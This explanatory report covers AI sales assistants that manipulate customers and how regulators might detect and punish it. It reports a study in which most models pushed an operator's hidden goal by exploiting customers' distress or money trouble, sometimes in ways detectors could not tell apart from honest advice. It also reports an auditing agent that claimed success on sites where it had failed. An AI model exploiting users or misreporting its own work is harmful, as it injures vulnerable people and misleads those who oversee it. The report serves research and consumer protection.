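In November 2026, Bohan Jiang of Arizona State University and three co-authors tested whether an auditor could recognise manipulation from a customer's chat with a company's assistant. For *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, they wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether an airline passenger should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They first asked each model 20 times what it would recommend without a business goal. If the model clearly preferred one option, they made the other one the operator's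 goal, so any rise in recommendations of that option had to come from the operator's instruction.

The customers' messages came in matched pairs. In one message, the customer disclosed anxiety, money trouble, a lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. In the other, the customer stated the opposite. Two language models judged whether each reply pushed the operator's goal and whether it exploited the customer's situation, for example by using it as a reason to decide immediately. Sympathy alone did not count. The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and measured targeting as

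τ = (*E*₁ − *E*₀ for vulnerable customers) − (*E*₁ − *E*₀ for matched customers),

where *E*₁ is the share of replies that exploit the customer's situation when the assistant has a goal, and *E*₀ is the share when it has none. Subtracting the matched customers matters because an assistant can also use good fortune as a lever, for instance by telling someone with plenty of money to buy the expensive option.

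Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. The table shows the combined results for the nine open models. The last two columns give τ in percentage points.

| What the operator told the assistant | Replies that pushed the goal | Targeting of distress | Targeting of money trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | – | – |
| A goal | 54.1% | 6.7 | 10.4 |
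| A goal to keep hidden while sounding neutral | 26.2% | 0.4 (could be chance) | 10.2 |
| A goal that management and lawyers had approved | 62.5% | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| A goal worth 100 points per success | 69.3% | 11.6 | 15.8 |

In one case, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the goal of getting a customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home. The customer was anxious and felt unwell, and the model told them that being so overwhelmed was a reason to rest in a dark room. By contrast, GPT-5.4 mini was supposed to sell seat selection but advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instruction.

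The operator asked for the push, but most of the instructions did not ask the assistant to use the customer's troubles, so the exploitation was emergent. It was also close to chosen manipulation, because the assistant had just read about the customer's difficulty and recommended something it would have advised against if nobody had set a goal. The study covered single replies in invented situations and did not test whether real customers would follow the advice.

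### What detectors can and cannot tell

The researchers next trained detectors on replies from the open models and tested them on new scenarios, new instructions and the six commercial models. The hardest task was to separate replies that exploited the customer's situation from replies that argued for the same option on its merits. Half the test replies were of each kind, so guessing would score 50%. Small language models trained for the task were right 79% of the time when they read only the reply and 83% when they also read the customer's message. Models not trained for the task averaged at most 62%.

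The detectors worked least well for the customers who most needed them. One of the best missed 28.6% of the open models' exploitative replies to customers in money trouble, compared with 10.4% for customers without money worries. Kind and exploitative replies may be easy to confuse because both mention the customer's difficulty. Detection got even worse when the training data left out one of the four kinds of vulnerability.

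An auditor who wants to hold the operator responsible also has to show that the operator's goal led the model to push an option, since models sometimes do this without being told to. When commercial models were instructed to hide the goal, the detectors performed close to chance. Given one reply driven by a goal and one that was not, they picked the right one 53% of the time. Two people who read a sample of 50 such replies from both sources scored 56% and 66%. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised their score to 84%, but they still did much worse on styles of concealment they had not been trained on.

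Hiding the goal did not make the exploitation harder to detect. An outsider may therefore be able to show that an assistant used someone's distress to sell them something, without being able to show that anyone told it to.

### When most alarms are false

An accuracy of 79% on a balanced test would be much less useful in practice than it seems, because exploitative replies are probably much rarer in real chats. If 1% of 10,000 replies were exploitative and the detector were right 79% of the time on both kinds, it would correctly flag 79 exploitative replies and wrongly flag 2,079 others.

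| Kind of reply | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 100 | 79 |
| Not exploitative | 9,900 | 2,079 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,158 |

Only 79 of the 2,158 alarms, about 4%, are correct. A regulator that accused a company based on one alarm would nearly always be wrong.

The calculation is a simplification because the 79% applies to replies that already push a product. The researchers also tested detectors on a more realistic mix of replies, in which 9.1% were exploitative pushes. The detectors caught 58% to 67% of the exploitative replies, and between 53% and 65% of their alarms were correct. If the best of these detectors kept the same error rates when only 1% of replies were exploitative, about 16% of its alarms would be correct. Nobody appears to have measured the share of exploitative replies in real customer chats.

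Even a detector with so many false alarms can save work. Someone who read the 2,158 flagged replies would find 79 exploitative ones, compared with about 22 in a random sample of the same size. The detector can also help compare companies. The 79% detector would flag 21.6% of replies from a company whose assistant exploits customers in 1% of replies, and 26.8% from one whose assistant does so in 10%. A thousand replies from each would usually be enough to tell the two apart. The comparison is fair only if the detector makes the same mistakes about both companies' ordinary replies, which may not be true for a bank and a toy shop, for example.

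An auditor could also pose as a customer and send a live assistant the researchers' matched messages. If the assistant recommended the voucher more often to people who said money was tight, the auditor would have evidence of different treatment without needing access to the assistant's instructions. But the difference could have an innocent explanation, so someone would still have to read the replies.

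### An AI agent that audits websites

Pages are harder to audit than single replies, because a misleading design can extend over several screens. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, by Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, tested whether an agent could audit the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. California's privacy law lets people request the data these companies hold about them. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, had to find out how to make such a request, fill in the form without sending it, and report which of eight dark patterns it had met.

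The researchers first went through 100 of the sites by hand to check its answers. Even people who had studied the same definitions found the judgements difficult. On the first 20 sites, the two annotators' agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed the unclear cases, it rose to 0.74 on the next 20.

The agent classified 70.8% of cases correctly when given only the definitions. Telling it to act as an auditor increased its false alarms. Worked examples helped most, and it reached 86.7% when given both examples and a set way of reasoning. The table shows its results for four of the patterns.

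| Dark pattern | Share of real cases found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| A distracting element that dominates the page | 100% | 84.0% |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Instructions scattered over many pages | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Hidden information | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The agent did well when the evidence was on one screen. It missed most cases of hidden information, such as a disguised link or a section that it never expanded. An automated audit could easily overlook a hidden cancel button for the same reason.

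Sun and colleagues based many of the worked examples on the same 100 sites they used to test the agent. They removed the details of individual companies, but the agent may still be less accurate on unfamiliar sites. They had no human answers for the other 356 sites, so nobody knows how often the agent was wrong there. They ran it only once on each site, and its answers could vary between runs.

The agent failed to finish the task on 19% of the sites. It often reported these failures as successes, claiming success on 89% of the 356 sites when the true figure was 79%. About half of the failures came from software crashes and from security checks that block automated visitors, such as CAPTCHAs. In another 10%, the agent could not find the request page. Some of those pages may have been hard to find by design, but the researchers counted these cases as failures rather than dark patterns.

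The agent found unnecessary barriers on about half of the sites it completed, including demands for biometric checks. The audit cost about $0.52 per site, and Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to pick out suspicious sites for people to review. A regulator could afford to repeat the audit often, which would help with sites that are running experiments, because each visit shows only one variant. The auditor might see the newspaper's honest page while half the readers see the false stock warning, but repeated visits with different browsers and accounts could reveal both. The auditor would still need the newspaper's records to find out whether 12 subscriptions are really left.

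### Whether the EU's AI Act requires intent

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain forms of manipulation since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

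An effect can therefore count even if nobody wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. However, the word "purposefully" could mean that somebody must have chosen the technique for its power to manipulate. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and include systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without their developers wanting this. On that reading, the ban could cover the chatbot that learned to encourage addictions in susceptible users. But the guidelines do not bind the courts. Selected manipulation would also be a difficult first case, because no person or model recognised the technique as manipulative.

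The harm requirement excludes more cases, because one unwanted newspaper subscription is unlikely to be significant harm to the subscriber. The ban also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up the losses of 60,000 people, but the outcome would be uncertain. The preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

A second ban in Article 5 fits targeting better. It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting their behaviour. It does not contain the word "purposefully". An algorithm that learned to send false warnings to people in debt might fall under this ban if the harm were serious enough. The list leaves out loneliness and anxiety, although they are among the weaknesses that a companion app or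 a sales assistant could most easily exploit.

### The Digital Services Act and older consumer law

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies more directly to ordinary web design. It forbids online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, whether or not the interfaces use AI or cause significant harm. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains two large gaps in this rule. Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and it excludes any practice that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. The newspaper's subscription page falls outside it on both grounds.

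An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, covers the false stock warning. It prohibits misleading information about a product's availability, and authorities can act without proving intention or negligence. They can also require a business to produce evidence for a factual claim, so the newspaper could have to show that only 12 subscriptions were left. The regulator would not need to know who or what wrote the warning.

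The directive is less precise about designs that contain no false statement, such as a cancel link that is hard to find. A regulator usually has to argue that such a design would change an average consumer's decision. Results from an experiment loop might prove this, for example by showing that fewer people cancel with one menu than with another.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the existing bans and add new ones for digital services. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it before it can become law, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

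Its Article 10 would prohibit any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The wording resembles the Digital Services Act's, but the article would apply to every business that sells to consumers online, which would close both gaps in that law. "Likely to" refers to the effect of the interface, so a regulator would not need to know whether a person or an agent designed it. In the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate by itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

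The proposal would also blacklist ten designs, making them illegal in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says they include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to these ten without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside the digital section.

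Another clause treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A chatbot that tells a departing user it has one more thing to say could then break consumer law even if the user buys nothing. But for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the proposal mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate.

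The rules on targeting are narrower than the rest. The ban on harmful personalised prices applies only when the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and the business has no duty to find out. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising does not contain it. A contextual bandit can learn who responds to pressure without anyone labelling those people as vulnerable, so its operator could truthfully say it did not know they were. The general ban in Article 10 might still apply.

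Commentators also disagree about how the proposal defines vulnerability. The definition covers disability, age and credulity, and adds any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as progress because it recognises that anyone can become vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold could exclude people who are merely tired, lonely or short of money, although companies can detect and use those states.

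### The Federal Trade Commission and Amazon Prime

The United States has no general federal law on dark patterns. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Neither test requires intent, so a false claim that stock is limited can be deceptive whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

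The FTC can get an order to stop a practice more easily than it can get money. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of winning refunds in court under Section 5. The FTC therefore prefers to use more specific laws, such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which covers online subscriptions that renew automatically. It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

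The largest case under this law concerned Amazon Prime. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes to make cancelling easier because they would have hurt profits.

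Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, for a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, but the judge had already ruled that it broke the law by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms.

People designed Amazon's pages, and the FTC could quote their internal discussions. An agent that tested account menus and kept the one with the fewest cancellations might arrive at a similar cancellation process without leaving such discussions behind. The FTC could still enforce the legal requirement to provide a simple way to cancel. A civil penalty would be harder to win, because the FTC has to show that the company knew it was breaking the rules or that the circumstances imply it knew. A company that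 never looked at its winning pages might argue that it didn't know. A court might answthat a company should expect this result when it lets an agent minimise cancellations.

### Who is liable when an agent wrote the page

In both legal systems, responsibility falls first on the operator, which runs the page, makes the sale and takes the money. In a 2015 case about a Hungarian cable company, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving false information to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did so by mistake. An employee made the mistake in that case, but the court's reasoning does not depend on a human having made it.

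In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, saying that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The small-claims decision binds no other court, but a consumer court elsewhere would have little apparent reason to prefer the airline's argument.

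The law is less clear about when the company that made the model or the testing software shares the blame. The AI Act's bans apply to businesses that supply a manipulative system and to those that use one. A supplier whose general-purpose agent became manipulative only after the newspaper gave it a sales target would probably argue that the newspaper had caused the problem. In the US, the FTC acted in 2024 against Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that could produce false customer reviews, but it withdrew the order in December 2025. The EU's new product-liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, make software developers liable for some defects. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who had only paid for an unwanted subscription.

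The operator's contract with its supplier may determine which of them finally bears the cost, but it does not remove the operator's duties to its customers.

### Which experiment records regulators can demand

Once an investigation begins, regulators can get far more than an auditor can see from outside. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony before it files a case. In its complaint against Credit Karma, it quoted the company's explanation of why the false claim had won its A/B test. The FTC can also order companies that it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing to answer questions for a general study. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies with companion chatbots, including Meta and OpenAI, and asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm.

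Consumer authorities in the EU can demand any relevant documents and data, inspect a company's premises and make test purchases under a false identity. The Digital Services Act allows closer scrutiny of the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can make them explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, including recommenders. Approved researchers can request data to study risks to society, and rules in force since October 2025 list A/B test results as an example of the data they can request. An academic could in principle ask YouTube or TikTok how a ranking experiment affected users. The newspaper is too small and the wrong kind of service to be covered, so researchers could not use these rules to see its tests.

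To investigate an experiment loop, a regulator would need the agent's goal and instructions, every variant with the dates it ran, the rule that assigned visitors to variants, and all the results, including those for subgroups and guardrail metrics. The records the agent opened before it wrote a variant would help to show whether the agent chose to manipulate people or the experiments selected a variant that happened to do so. The losing variants matter too, because if an honest page lost narrowly to a false one, the difference between their conversion rates gives an estimate of how many people the falsehood affected.

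None of these powers creates a general duty to keep such records. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but ordinary marketing is not on its list of high-risk uses. A company that routinely deletes losing variants and agents' logs may have nothing to hand over when a regulator asks.

The DETOUR bills in the US Congress would have required scrutiny before an experiment began. Senators introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. The bills applied to online services with more than 100 million users. These services would have needed users' informed consent for behavioural or psychological experiments, and would have had to tell users about the experiments at least every 90 days. Each company would also have had to set up its own independent board to review the experiments, and register the board with the FTC.

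A board of this kind could ask how a test might affect people, which most of the companies' own checks do not cover. But it could not examine every experiment closely at YouTube's pace of about a hundred a week. It would have to approve classes of experiment in advance and check a sample, or limit how many experiments an agent may run.

### The case against broad rules

Industry groups argue that Europe already has enough law. Three weeks before the Digital Fairness Act proposal appeared, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, warned that the act could duplicate existing rules and called for stronger enforcement of those rules (Peters, 2026, *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*). *Digital Fairness Act*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, adds that recent consumer reforms are still settling in,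 while cross-border investigations and class actions have been increasing.

The Amazon Prime case supports this argument. In 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, Amazon agreed with the Commission to let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks. This agreement was made under the old directive, three years before the American settlement. False stock warnings are also already illegal, so a new ban would add little for the clearest cases of deception.

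Existing law has not stopped these designs from spreading. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that it often prohibits them, but says that regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case through complex assessments. A blacklist would make that proof unnecessary. The DSA Observatory (2026) traces the problem to a conflict between companies that profit from people's time, attention and money and users who want to decide for themselves. On that view, stricter enforcement against individual pages would not remove the incentive to make them.

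Vagueness is a more serious objection to the general ban. The bright "Subscribe" button is one borderline case, and even the trained annotators in the data-broker audit often disagreed about real websites. A small shop can't be sure what a court will consider "likely to manipulate" and might give up harmless tests to be safe, while large companies can afford lawyers to argue over the boundary. Requiring review only for experiments has another drawback, because a company could avoid review by showing everyone an untested page, and then nobody would measure the harm.

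A list of forbidden designs is much clearer, but like a company's own bans, it covers only the tactics that somebody has named. The Commission could add new ones, although the Parliament and the member states usually get two months to object. At A/B Agent's pace, a loop would complete more than 35 rounds of experiments in that time.
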